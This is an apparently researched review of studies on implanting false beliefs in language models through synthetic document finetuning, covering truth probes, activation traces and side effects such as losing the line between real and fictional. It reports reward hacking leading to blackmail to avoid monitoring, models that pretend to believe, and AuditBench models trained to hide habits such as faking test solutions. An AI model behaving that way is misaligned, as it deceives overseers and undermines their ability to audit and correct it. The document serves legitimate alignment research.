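In two studies, more capable models were no better at resisting false documents. If they were better at it, SDF would soon stop working. Wang and colleagues tested three Claude models of increasing capability, which accepted egregious claims to about the same degree. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in open models with between 1 and 72 billion weights. As the models grew, belief stayed roughly level on open-ended questions and rose on the multiple-choice and side-by-side tests. The same team also trained the GPT-4.1 series on invented conversations, and the largest model had the strongest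 false beliefs.

Llama 3.3 70B scored highest among the open models, but the researchers had used it to develop the method. Gemma and Qwen models sometimes scored about 20 points lower on the multiple-choice and side-by-side tests.

Most of these results come from a single training run per claim, so it is unclear how much they would vary with repeated training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports five SDF runs in the same setting, each on a different sample of documents. The results varied little compared with the effects of SDF in that paper, which were typically 30 to 60 percentage points. But any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents, so completely new documents could produce more variation.

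Later experiments have reproduced the basic effect, but the false beliefs didn't always spread as far. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested 25 new claims in Qwen3-8B with only 10,000 documents each, and the SDF models again used the claims in other tasks and defended them when challenged. A smaller experiment, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, compared models of two sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model extended the false belief to related questions but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same, while the 8-billion-parameter model kept unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always extend the false one.

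Opinions may generalize less easily than facts. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The training changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked directly, but not in practical tasks or on loosely related topics. Finetuning on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative views did change how models handled a practical task.

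### Does an implanted belief shape later learning?

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns afterward. Their experiment concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, such as by making a program exit before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can become misaligned in other ways, for example by attempting blackmail to avoid being monitored. Describing reward hacking as acceptable in a prompt during training can prevent this broader misalignment.

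Jose and Stastny tried to replace the prompt with an implanted belief. Using Slocum and colleagues' recipe, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix weaknesses. The model passed adapted versions of the same tests by expressing the belief in direct answers, applying it in related tasks and defending it in debate.

They then trained this model and the original one by reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which rewarded cheating. The SDF model became more misaligned than the original. Its overall misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs of the original model. If the documents made no difference, the four highest scores would all belong to the SDF model only once in 126 times. The prompt kept misalignment close to the level of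 models that never learned to cheat, so if the implanted belief had worked the same way, the SDF model should have learned to cheat without becoming misaligned in other ways.

SDF did steer later learning when the association was new. After training on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can predictably add an association but has unpredictable effects when it has to override an existing one, such as the link between cheating and bad behavior. Their documents concerned value judgments about what is acceptable, while the cake documents make a factual claim about oven temperature. But the cake claim also has to override what the model learned earlier, so a model that defends 450°F in a debate may still learn from new recipes differently from a model that acquired that belief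 in pretraining.

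## Whether the model represents an implanted fact as true

A model that defends 450°F in a debate may only be pretending to believe it, and models that pretend can pass many tests of belief. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four of Wang and colleagues' question-based tests of belief when a system prompt instructed it to pretend to believe a false claim about honey spoiling. Its scores stayed at or near 100% when the prompt also included a warning that the model had just learned something false.

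These tests may still work on a model that nobody has asked to pretend. Using them to develop new ways to implant beliefs is riskier, because researchers who keep whatever raises the score may end up with a method that teaches the model to pretend.

Questions where a false answer would cause harm reveal some cases where a model is only pretending to believe an implanted fact, but not all. For example, the reasoning model R1 gave harmful answers in a scenario that its prompt labeled as fictional, even though its reasoning acknowledged the label.

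Documents can also produce belief-like answers without presenting the claim as true. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes training Qwen3-32B on documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim even though the claim is false. The model then acted to a moderate extent as though the claim were true when this was harmless, but much less when it would harm the user.

### Applying a truth probe

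A truth probe is a linear probe that separates true statements from false ones. In its simplest form, researchers average the model's activations over many true statements and over many false ones, and use the difference as a direction:

$$w = \bar{a}_{\text{true}} - \bar{a}_{\text{false}}, \qquad p = \sigma(w \cdot a + b)$$

Here $a$ is the list of activations for a new statement, $b$ sets the threshold, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. A statement with $p$ above 0.5 counts as true.

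Wang and colleagues fitted such a probe to Claude 3.5 Haiku using 200 pairs of correct and incorrect translations between Spanish and English. It was also right about 95% of the time on statements about cities and the sizes of numbers, so it was detecting something that true statements on unrelated subjects share. When they applied it to implanted claims, it generally rated the false version as more likely to be true than the correct one.

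Slocum and colleagues repeated this with Llama 3.3 70B and more claims. They fitted their probe on 200 statements that put real things into categories, for example by calling a Colombian airline a company (true) or an artist (false). The test then had three steps:

1. Take multiple-choice questions about an implanted claim, each with one true and one false option, such as an inverse square and an inverse cube law of gravity.
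2. Append each option to the question in turn and record the activations at the last token.
3. Count the question as showing belief only if the probe classifies the false answer as true and the true answer as false.

A probe that guessed at random would pass a quarter of the questions, and one that classified everything as true would pass none. SDF models scored highly on all but the least plausible claims. On those claims where they scored highly, the probe now classified the original fact as false, so SDF had done more than add a second acceptable answer.

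Prompted models also scored highly on the probe, although they had given up the same claims under pressure. The probe may detect what is true according to the current text, which could differ from what the model would maintain elsewhere. Or a prompt may change a model's beliefs for the length of a conversation. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes prompts that seemed to do this, so a model that contradicted its earlier statements might not have been lying. When Slocum and colleagues added the warning about false finetuning, the probe's belief scores fell more for prompted models than for SDF models, in line with their answers.

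The format of the statements also affects the scores. When the claims appeared in ordinary chat answers, the scores for SDF models were more moderate, while the original model, which had no implanted claims, scored surprisingly high. The probe is probably less reliable on text that differs from its training examples.

### How far to trust the probe

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) provides some evidence that the directions probes find play a part in a model's answers and don't merely correlate with truth. Pushing a model's activations along such a direction reliably changed its later behavior. But the probes' readings were only moderately coherent with one another, so there is reason not to take any single reading too literally.

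*What happens when you train models on false facts* reports some odd individual probe values. One of the study's "egregiously false" facts was that astronomers had discovered a new dwarf planet in 2024, yet before any SDF the probe gave this claim a value of 0.94 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.85 in an 8-billion-parameter one. Training on the cake documents raised the value for the false baking claim from 0.27 to 0.80 in the smaller model, but only from 0.09 to 0.47 in the larger one. Nobody has shown that these values are calibrated as probabilities, so 0.47 does not necessarily mean that the larger model was undecided.

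SDF also affected the probe's readings for statements unrelated to the implanted claim. The study used 40 simple statements, some true (the Great Wall of China is in China) and some false (Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*). In the larger model, the average gap between the probe's readings for true and false statements fell from 0.88 before training to between 0.67 and 0.78 afterward, depending on which of three false claims the model was trained on. Refitting the probe after training did not remove the effect.

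The study attributes this loss to the falsehood of the documents, because training on flight-booking dialogues or on conversations with a helpful assistant left the gap unchanged. But training on mathematical problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so a change of subject might explain some or all of the loss. The test used 40 statements, which are too few to tell whether it does.

### Searching for any difference

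An ordinary truth probe shows which side of a line an implanted claim falls on. It doesn't show that the model represents the claim in the same way as its other knowledge, because some other direction in the activations might still separate the two. Slocum and colleagues searched for such a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that made it affordable to implant many facts at once:

1. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model, with 40,000 synthetic documents for each fact, or 1.6 million in all.
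2. They added 20 facts that they had not implanted. Each of the 60 facts formed a "domain" of true and false statements about one topic.
3. They fitted a probe on 59 domains to separate true statements from false ones, labeling the implanted falsehoods as false.
4. They tested the probe on the remaining domain and repeated the procedure so that each domain was held out in turn.

Holding out a domain prevents the probe from succeeding by memorizing the right answers about Kansas or Roman concrete. It has to learn something from falsehoods in other domains that also applies to the held-out one.

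The true implanted facts are a control. If the training set contained only false implanted facts and untouched ones, a probe could learn to classify anything from the synthetic documents as false. The 20 true facts come from the same kind of documents, so a probe that used this shortcut would misclassify them. The untouched facts test whether the probe still works on the model's ordinary knowledge.

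The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on all the events after the model's knowledge cutoff and on three of the five events before it. So no single direction that worked for the other domains detected the false claims about these events.

The result for later events is not very surprising, since the model had no knowledge that could conflict with the documents. The three earlier events are better evidence that SDF can replace a belief, because the true versions could have appeared in the model's original training text. Even there, the test rules out only differences that a linear probe can find, and a more complex detector might find others.

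Slocum and colleagues also fitted the probe without the true implanted facts, so it could use any trace of the synthetic documents. It then detected more of the earlier events, but still often classified two of the five as true. It still missed the later events. SDF therefore leaves a detectable trace on some claims, and part of that trace is related to the documents' origin.

### Why a detectable claim may still be believed

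A model's activations might distinguish an implanted claim from other claims by its source or style, even if the model treats the claim as true in everything it does. A person can likewise remember which textbook a fact came from without doubting the fact.

Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what their stricter probe relied on. This second network breaks activations down into many separate features, and researchers interpret each feature by looking at the text that activates it most. The team fitted a similar probe on all 60 domains and examined the 20 features most closely aligned with it, in either direction.

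Some of these features were obviously related to falsehood. One was active on conspiracy theories, and another on wrong statements about geography and history, such as the claim that Toronto is the capital of Canada. A third was active on hypothetical questions, such as how long a snail would take to go around the Moon. The model may therefore represent some implanted claims a little like imagined scenarios, which would be a reason to doubt that it fully believes them.

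The probe also associated truth with text about normal, typical or cautious choices. The synthetic documents often present their claim as surprising, so the probe may have separated surprising claims from unsurprising ones. The true implanted facts may not fully control for this, because describing a true fact usually takes less language of surprise than claiming that the Berlin Wall was a hoax.

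Even a trace unrelated to disbelief could become a problem for SDF. A sufficiently capable model with information about the method might detect that certain claims share this trace and infer that they are probably false.

### Teaching a model to find its own false facts

Wang and colleagues suggest a more demanding standard, under which a model should be unable to tell its true beliefs from implanted false ones even after it is finetuned to do so. For example, researchers could teach a model 100 false facts, train it to say which facts are false using 50 of them along with true facts, and then test it on the other 50.

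If the model identifies the remaining falsehoods, it must contain information that distinguishes them, because memorizing the first 50 labels would not help. This test is harder to pass than the stricter probe test because finetuning can adjust the model's whole computation, while a probe uses only one direction in one layer.

Finetuning also deals with a weakness of asking the model directly. A model that could find the falsehoods might not try to, and a future model might have a reason to hide that it can. Finetuning rewards the model for using whatever ability it has. If it still did no better than chance on the second 50, that would be strong evidence that the implanted facts had become hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge.

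Current SDF models would probably not meet this standard, since Slocum and colleagues could already detect most implanted falsehoods with a linear probe. Detecting them would again be ambiguous because the model might have learned to recognize synthetic documents, so this test would also need true implanted facts as a control.

### Traces of the training topic

SDF can leave marks that are visible even when the model reads something unrelated. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models finetuned on a narrow subject, 20 of them with SDF. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and compared the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens:

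$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(h^{\text{finetuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\big)$$

where $h_{i,j}$ is the activation at token $j$ of sample $i$. If finetuning affected only how the model handles cakes, this average should contain little about cakes, since few of the samples mention them.

They then translated the average difference into words. For a small Gemma model trained on the false cake claims, the words included "culinary". They also added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations while it wrote. When they asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about a method of baking cakes.

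To measure how much the traces reveal, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had trained on. With the traces and five questions to the models, GPT-5 identified the general subject or purpose of the training in 91% of cases, compared with 39% without the traces, even with 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the models overfit to the single topic of the documents, which would also explain why models trained without web pages bring up that topic unprompted. To test this, they replaced the part of the trained models' activations that lies along the average difference from the original model with the original model's values. The models then predicted the synthetic documents less well, but two of the three predicted ordinary web text better.

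Mixing ordinary web text into the training data removed most of the trace. One web page for every ten synthetic documents already reduced it a lot, and with equal numbers of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. The smallest amount of web text also weakened the implanted beliefs in Llama 3.2 1B, but the effect was smaller in two other models.

Slocum and colleagues mixed the documents with an equal number of web pages when training their main models, so those models probably have much weaker traces of the documents' topics. To save computation, they left out the web pages when training the model with 40 implanted facts. Its training data was less narrow because it covered 40 topics, but some traces may still have helped the stricter probe. Such traces would show what the documents were about, not whether the model represents their claims as true.

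### A model that adopts claims from its prompt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B to adopt any claim placed between two markers in its prompt. They included some true claims in the training data so that the markers would not signal falsehood.

On simple questions about new claims, the model's belief rate was 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. These rates appear to include answers in which the model named the prompt as its source. If those answers don't count as belief, the rate was about 54% with 100 claims and 76% with 4,000.

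The trained model did worse on claims from outside sources, such as false statements people wrote for a fact-checking dataset. More training claims helped here too, raising the share of these that the model adopted without naming the prompt from about 16% after training on 100 claims to 60% after 4,000.

A larger model with 27 billion parameters acted on about 90% of the new claims, but it left the prompt unmentioned at most 20% of the time. It seems to have learned mainly to follow the markers, so an answer that agrees with a claim does not necessarily show that the model believes it.

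Sutradhar and Roger challenged the smaller model by having a user tell it twice that reliable sources contradicted what it said. The trained model stuck to the false claim in 47% of conversations, compared with fewer than 1% for the original model.

### Looking for signs of doubt

Sutradhar and Roger also checked whether the model registered the claims as false without saying so in its answer. They used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in a middle layer affects the final layer, and therefore which words it makes the model more likely to produce. The lens multiplies the activation $h_\ell$ in layer $\ell$ by the estimated effect $J_\ell$, then converts the result $J_\ell h_\ell$ into a ranking of words in the same way that the model converts its final activations.

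They counted how many of the ten highest-ranked tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. The table gives the average count just after the model had read a claim between the markers, before it began to answer:

| Model | Claim in the prompt | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained with SDF on one claim | The same claim | 0.006 |
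| Trained with SDF on one claim | A different false claim | 0.324 |
| Trained to adopt claims in the prompt | False | 0.013 |
| Trained to adopt claims in the prompt | True | 0.010 |

Reassuringly, an SDF model that showed no sign of doubt about its implanted claim still reacted to other false claims. In contrast, the model trained to adopt claims hardly distinguished false claims from true ones.

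This method has an advantage over a truth probe because it isn't fitted to examples labeled true and false. But the absence of words like "wrong" doesn't show that the model believes a claim. The training also made these words rarer for false statements placed in the system prompt without the markers, lowering their count from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model did not change the results, so the models themselves had apparently become less likely to flag falsehoods in their instructions.

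If the count of signs of doubt measured how deeply the model believed a claim, the model should keep claims with higher counts less often when challenged. The model trained to adopt claims showed no such relationship. The rank correlation between the count and how often it kept a claim under challenge was 0.03, where −1 would mean that it always kept claims with more signs of doubt less often.

### Training on the measure itself

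The trained model still sometimes wrote that it was relying on the facts provided. To stop this, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded the model if it acted as though the claim was true and never named the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning.

This training raised the belief rate, in some tests to the level of ordinary SDF. However, the reward used almost the same definition of belief as the tests. A model can earn it by coming to believe the claim or by learning not to mention where the claim came from. Before this training, a mention of the prompt was useful evidence that the model was following an instruction. Afterward, the absence of such a mention is much weaker evidence of belief.

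The belief rate can be high for reasons unrelated to what it is supposed to measure. In one failed run with a higher learning rate, it reached 100% because the model wrote almost no reasoning, which left little room to mention the prompt.

The Jacobian lens was not part of the reward, so it provides a more independent check. After reinforcement learning, the model tended to be easier to argue out of claims that showed more signs of doubt, with a correlation of −0.37. The reward could still have influenced the lens indirectly, because a model gets no reward when it calls a claim false and may become less inclined to produce such words. This effect can't explain the near-zero counts in the table, which come from the model before reinforcement learning.

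## Invented companies and the loss of the line between real and fictional

Training documents can change a model's answers about subjects the documents never mention. Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 40,000 documents about an imaginary AI company, Nexus Research, and its language model, PRISM-4. In one document, the company's billing department writes to Stanford University about a $12,750 invoice that the university has disputed. After training, the model treated Nexus Research as a real company, as intended, but it also became far more likely to describe Harry Potter as real.

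The documents come from AuditBench, a set of models with hidden habits that researchers practice finding. Nutter and colleagues used four of these habits: putting animal welfare first, praising every idea from people who say they do safety research at Anthropic, faking solutions to programming problems by writing the expected answers into the code, and subtly promoting AI. They trained a separate model for each habit without mixing in web pages. The main experiment also used no document tag. The figures below are averages over the four models unless they concern a single habit.

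### Four groups of names

The test for reality drift uses 151 names of people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. Some are real, some come from famous fiction, and some were made up by the researchers, who checked online that nothing by those names existed. The remaining few are the names in the training documents.

For each name $e$, the model reads an unfinished answer such as "Is Narnia real or fictional? It is". The researchers compare the probabilities of the two possible continuations:

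$$b(e) = \text{average of } \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

The average covers seven wordings of the question and three system prompts. The researchers had tried fifteen wordings and kept those on which the original models clearly separated real things from unreal ones. These are the results for Qwen3-14B:

| Group | Names | Examples | Original model | After SDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
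| Real | 50 | Marie Curie, penicillin | 93% | 90% |
| Famous fiction | 49 | Sherlock Holmes, Narnia | 8% | 52% |
| Made up for the test | 47 | Orrenhaus Labs, Fostinel Serum | 6% | 59% |
| In the training documents | 5 | Nexus Research, PRISM-4 | 25% | 95% |

The gap between the scores for real and made-up things fell from 87 points to 31, a drift of 56 points. For famous fiction, the gap fell from 85 to 39. The score for the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner* rose from 3% to 53%, and Harry Potter's rose from 1% to 55%. Llama 3.3 70B drifted about as much, and its score for made-up things rose from 17% to 71%.

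Real things kept nearly all of their score, whereas models forget facts about real towns after learning about invented ones. A rough calculation with the group averages suggests that the model lost some of its ability to tell real things from made-up ones, rather than just becoming more likely to say "real" in every answer. The odds it gave that a made-up thing is real rose from about 1:17 to about 1.4:1, a factor of 25. The same factor would have raised the score for real things from 93% to 99.7%, but it fell to 90%.

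The drift also appeared early. For the optimism habit, the gap was 35 points after half a pass over the documents and 37 after four passes, although the habit itself became much stronger over that period. Changing the adapter size or the random seed made little difference.

### Checking the scores against free answers

The measure compares two continuations and ignores all others. In four of the seven wordings, the original Qwen model typically gave these two a combined probability of less than 5%. A model could therefore score 55% for Harry Potter and still hardly ever generate the continuation that describes him as real.

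To check this, Nutter and colleagues let the models answer freely, eight times for each prompt, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each answer asserted that the thing exists. The two methods ranked the models and groups almost identically (correlation 0.97). In Qwen's free answers, made-up things scored 58%, close to their original score, but famous fiction scored 30%, compared with 53% for the same names on the word test. In Llama's free answers, famous fiction scored 18%, compared with 45% on the word test.

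The drift for famous fiction is therefore real but smaller than it appears in the word test, since the original models almost never asserted that fictional things exist. The free answers are also an imperfect measure, because the judge could classify only about a third of Llama's answers about made-up things after SDF, and the calculation left out the rest.

None of these tests shows how drift affects what a model does. A model that gives Fostinel Serum a better than even chance of existing might still decline to recommend it to a patient.

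### A calibration failure

The Brier penalty measures the error in a single probability. If $p$ is the probability that something is real and $y$ is 1 for a real thing and 0 for an unreal one, the penalty is

$$(p - y)^2$$

For the Tyrell Corporation, the squared error rose about 300-fold, from $0.03^2 = 0.0009$ to $0.53^2 \approx 0.28$. Someone who had never heard of the company and answered 50% would have an error of 0.25, which is lower than the trained model's.

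The group averages show that the trained models are miscalibrated. Of the 146 names that don't appear in the training documents, 50 (34%) are real. The original model's average score for these names was 36%, and the trained models' was 67%. One large penalty doesn't prove miscalibration, because a calibrated forecaster who says 53% should be wrong nearly half the time.

These figures also limit the expected calibration error (ECE), which is at least the difference between the average score and the share of names that are real, and at most the average distance between each score and the right answer. The ECE was therefore between 0.02 and 0.07 before training and between 0.33 and 0.40 afterward, whichever bins are used. These limits apply to the word test and would be different for a list with more real names.

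### What the probes show

Nutter and colleagues fitted truth probes to the original models using statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts, then applied them to statements such as "Narnia exists in the real world". The probes also detected a loss in Qwen, where the gap between real and made-up things fell from 30 points to 10.

In the model's answers, the gap between real and made-up things narrowed because made-up things gained more than 50 points while real things barely moved. In the probe readings, it narrowed mainly because real things fell from 76% to 60%, while made-up things rose only from 45% to 50%. The model therefore seems to have become credulous if judged by its answers, but to have begun doubting real things if judged by the probe. The answers are probably the better guide, because the probe judged existence poorly even in the original model, where it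 gave famous fiction an average of 52%.

Llama's probe ranked a random real thing above a random unreal one 84% of the time before training and 82% of the time after SDF. In the model's answers, however, the gap between real and made-up things shrank from 78 points to 23. Llama's activations apparently still contained most of the information about what is real, but its answers reflected much less of it. In Qwen, the probe's figure fell from 84% to 65%, so the information had become harder to read from the activations.

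The damage to ordinary facts was smaller. After SDF, the Qwen probe still ranked true statements above false ones 97 to 98% of the time on the kinds of statement used to fit it. When these statements followed a chat prompt, the figure was about 90%, compared with 98% in the original model.

### Interference with post-training

The proposed explanation is that SDF disturbs what post-training taught the model. A pretrained model continues novels as readily as encyclopedias, and training a finished assistant on raw documents may push it back toward that behavior.

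If this is right, the same documents should do less harm when a model is trained on them before post-training. Nutter and colleagues tested this on the pretrained version of Qwen3-14B. They trained all its weights on the animal welfare documents, mixed with an equal amount of web text, and then post-trained it themselves on 200,000 examples. A control model went through the same steps with more web text in place of the documents.

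Other made-up things scored only 5 points higher than in the control. Applying SDF to the finished control model, by contrast, raised their score to 61%. Belief in Nexus Research and PRISM-4 was 94 to 95% in both cases, so the model can learn that one invented company is real without becoming much more willing to believe in others.

The two models differ in more than when they were trained on the documents. Half of the mid-training data was web text, while SDF on the finished model apparently used the documents alone. The mid-trained model also expressed the habit less strongly, scoring 46 out of 100, compared with 66 after SDF on the finished model and 29 in the control.

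Doing the assistant training last may help by itself. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues followed SDF with finetuning on example conversations, which teach a model to hide its habit. Qwen's score for made-up things fell from 59% to 14%, but its belief in Nexus Research and PRISM-4 also fell, from 95% to 41%, and its score for real things fell from 90% to 74%. Conversations that lower a model's belief in everything can look like a cure for drift if one measures only the made-up names. A general loss of belief doesn't explain the mid-training result, where belief in Nexus Research survived.

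### Moving an adapter from the pretrained model

To avoid repeating post-training for every new set of documents, Nutter and colleagues propose "grafting", which means training the adapter on the pretrained model and then adding it to the finished assistant. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights before and after post-training and $\Delta$ is the change learned from the documents, the grafted model has the weights

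$$\theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

The right-hand side is the pretrained model plus the change from training on the documents plus the change from post-training. Grafting thus approximates mid-training while reusing post-training that the developer has already done. The match is inexact because, with real mid-training, post-training would have started from a model already trained on the documents.

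In Qwen, the gap between real and made-up things was 70 points in the grafted models, compared with 31 after SDF on the finished assistant and 87 in the original model. In Llama, the gap was 66 points with grafting instead of 23. Grafting avoided 68% of the drift in Qwen and 78% in Llama, and belief in Nexus Research and PRISM-4 was slightly stronger than with ordinary SDF. It didn't remove the problem, since Harry Potter still scored 25% in the grafted Qwen models. More training increased the drift. For the optimism habit, the gap fell from 75 points after half a pass over the documents to 62 after four passes.

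The strongest evidence that post-training matters comes from OLMo-3-32B, whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. Nutter and colleagues trained adapters on the animal welfare documents at different stages and added each one to the final assistant. The adapter trained before post-training reduced the gap only from 72 points to about 70, while adapters from later stages reduced it to between 42 and 49. The adapter trained just after the first stage of post-training reduced the gap about as much as one trained on the finished assistant. Because the documents and the final assistant were the same each time, this comparison isolates the effect of timing much better than the mid-training experiment.

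### The cost in behavior

A grafted adapter might do less damage simply because it has less effect. The researchers tested how strongly each model showed its habit with 200 requests designed to bring the habit out, and Claude scored each response on six yes-or-no questions. In Qwen, the average score was 25 out of 100 for the original model, 61 after ordinary SDF and 54 after grafting. The gap between the two methods was much larger in Llama, where the scores were 27, 75 and 43. Grafting changed Llama's behavior only about a third as much as ordinary SDF did, although belief in Nexus Research and PRISM-4 was almost complete.

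A further round of training nearly closed this gap in Llama's average score. This training rewarded models for hiding the habit under questioning but also included examples of it. Individual answers still differed. When a user with 12 sheep on two acres asked whether the land could support 20 more, the model with ordinary SDF raised serious concerns about the animals' welfare and advised against the plan, while the grafted model discussed carrying capacity and overgrazing.

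Weaker behavior can't explain all of the reduction in drift. In Qwen, the two methods produced the optimism habit about equally strongly (scores of 40 and 38), but the gap between real and made-up things was 77 points with grafting and 34 with ordinary SDF.

Grafting also suits documents better than conversations. Nutter and colleagues repeated an experiment in which finetuning on conversations containing bad medical advice makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ordinary finetuning made 15% of these answers harmful, while a grafted adapter made almost none harmful until the researchers at least doubled its weights. Someone who tested a grafted adapter only at its normal strength could wrongly conclude that the training data was harmless.

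Grafting helped less on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model trained with extensive reinforcement learning. It avoided 37% of the drift, and the model showed the habit about as strongly as with ordinary SDF. This test covered only one habit and one training run, so we can't yet tell whether grafting generally helps less in larger models.

### What the document tag does

The document tag that Slocum and colleagues used to stop models from bringing up an implanted claim also reduces drift. With a tag before each document, SDF on the finished Qwen assistant raised the figure for made-up things to 28% instead of 59%, and the figure for famous fiction to 26% instead of 52%. The tag prevented about half of the drift, since the average gap between real and made-up things was 87 points in the original model, 31 after SDF without the tag and 60 with it. Nutter and colleagues' description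 of the tag as largely removing the drift therefore seems generous.

It worked better together with grafting, which left a gap of 82 points, close to the original.

The tag also weakened the habits, by an average of 13 points with ordinary SDF and 10 with grafting. Most of this drop came from the optimism habit, whose score fell from about 40 to 12 with either method. The other three habits weakened much less, so the size of the drop depends heavily on what the documents teach.

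To recover the lost behavior, the researchers multiplied the adapter's weights by 1.5. The drift returned too:

| Training on tagged documents | Adapter strength | Strength of the habits | Gap between real and made-up things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SDF | 1 | 49 | 60 points |
| Ordinary SDF | 1.5 | 67 | 19 points |
| Grafting | 1 | 44 | 82 points |
| Grafting | 1.5 | 67 | 56 points |

At the higher strength, the two methods produced equally strong habits on average, but the grafted models still separated real from made-up things far better. This is further evidence that grafting does more than weaken the adapter. The table also shows that a tag is only a partial defense, because a developer who compensates for its effect on behavior can end up with more drift than without a tag.

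These results probably overstate the drift in the models that Slocum and colleagues trained with both a tag and an equal number of web pages. Nobody has run the reality test on those models, so it is unknown how well the tag and the web pages together protect against drift.

### Models with only a false fact

Drift was much smaller when the documents taught false facts instead of habits. Nutter and colleagues implanted five false claims in Qwen3-14B. Ordinary SDF reduced the gap between real and made-up things from 87 points to 67, while grafting reduced it to 81. Belief in the claims was somewhat lower in the grafted models, at 82% compared with 93% for ordinary SDF. At an earlier stage of ordinary training, when belief was about as strong as in the grafted models, the gap was 60 points, so stopping early would not have helped.

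One possible reason for the smaller drift is that the AuditBench documents repeatedly refer to an invented company and its product as if they were real. A model can predict such text better if it more readily treats unfamiliar names as real. Documents that make false claims about real things encourage this change less. The experiments don't test this explanation, and the two sets of documents may differ in other ways.

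*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* repeats the measurement on its 25 SDF models, which are versions of the smaller Qwen3-8B with one false fact each. Sutradhar and Roger paired every unreal name with a real one of the same kind, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine, so that a model couldn't score well just by doubting all minerals. The table gives the average probability that things are real:

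| Model | Real things | Invented things | Famous fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 1% | 0.2% |
| SDF on one false fact | 96% | 34% | 6% |
| Trained to adopt claims in the prompt | 96% | 12% | 1% |

The figures for real things cover only those paired with the invented ones. The gap between real and invented things was 62 points in the SDF models, compared with 94 in the original model. Reality drift therefore also occurs with a smaller model, different documents and different names. This time it affected unfamiliar names but hardly affected famous fiction, which the model had presumably read about often enough to recognize as fiction.

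The model that learned to adopt claims from its prompt drifted much less, even though its documents covered about a thousand facts. There are two likely reasons. The claim stated before each training document may have worked like a document tag, since the model did not learn to produce it. Sutradhar and Roger also mixed in ordinary requests with the original model's own answers, which trained the model to stay the same when the prompt contained no claim. Their results don't show how much each contributed.

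### Beliefs near the implanted one

Drift concerns names unrelated to the documents. A false fact may also affect beliefs connected to it, and some of these should change. For example, if astronomers really had found a new dwarf planet, schools would be a little more likely to have updated their science lessons.

The small probe study that used 40 simple true and false statements also examined this, in Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For each of three implanted claims, it used 20 related beliefs that the claim should make more likely, their negations, and 20 control statements that had nothing to do with it. One control was that sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins. The table shows the average change in the probe's readings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

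| Implanted claim | Model | Related beliefs | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| False baking advice | 3B | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| False baking advice | 8B | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | 0 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Math answers depend on location | 3B | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Math answers depend on location | 8B | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, related beliefs rose for all three claims, but control beliefs also moved. In the larger model, related beliefs rose only for the mathematical claim. The larger model's reading for the false baking advice rose by 0.38, but the beliefs that should have followed from it did not change. This is good for anyone who wants to limit side effects, but it also suggests that the claim was poorly connected to the model's other knowledge, a sign of a shallow belief.

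The readings don't behave like probabilities. The readings for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but for the baking advice in the smaller model, the averages added up to 0.88 before training and 1.09 afterward. The direction of a change is therefore more informative than its size.

The study also found that confident beliefs were the least stable. Related beliefs with very low readings rose the most, and those with high readings tended to fall, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between the starting value and the change. Some of this is expected, because a reading of 0.95 can hardly rise and noisy measurements tend to move toward the middle when repeated. But the control statements didn't show this pattern, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

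### Preferences and abilities

SDF can also make a model's choices less consistent. Nutter and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 items and used the answers to estimate the probability $P$ that a model would prefer one item to another. Their measure of decisiveness is the average of

$$|2P - 1|$$

over all pairs. If a model prefers one item 80% of the time, the pair scores 0.6, and a model that chooses at random scores 0. Ordinary SDF on the AuditBench documents reduced the average from 0.65 to 0.33 in Qwen and from 0.85 to 0.42 in Llama. With grafting it was 0.45 and 0.73.

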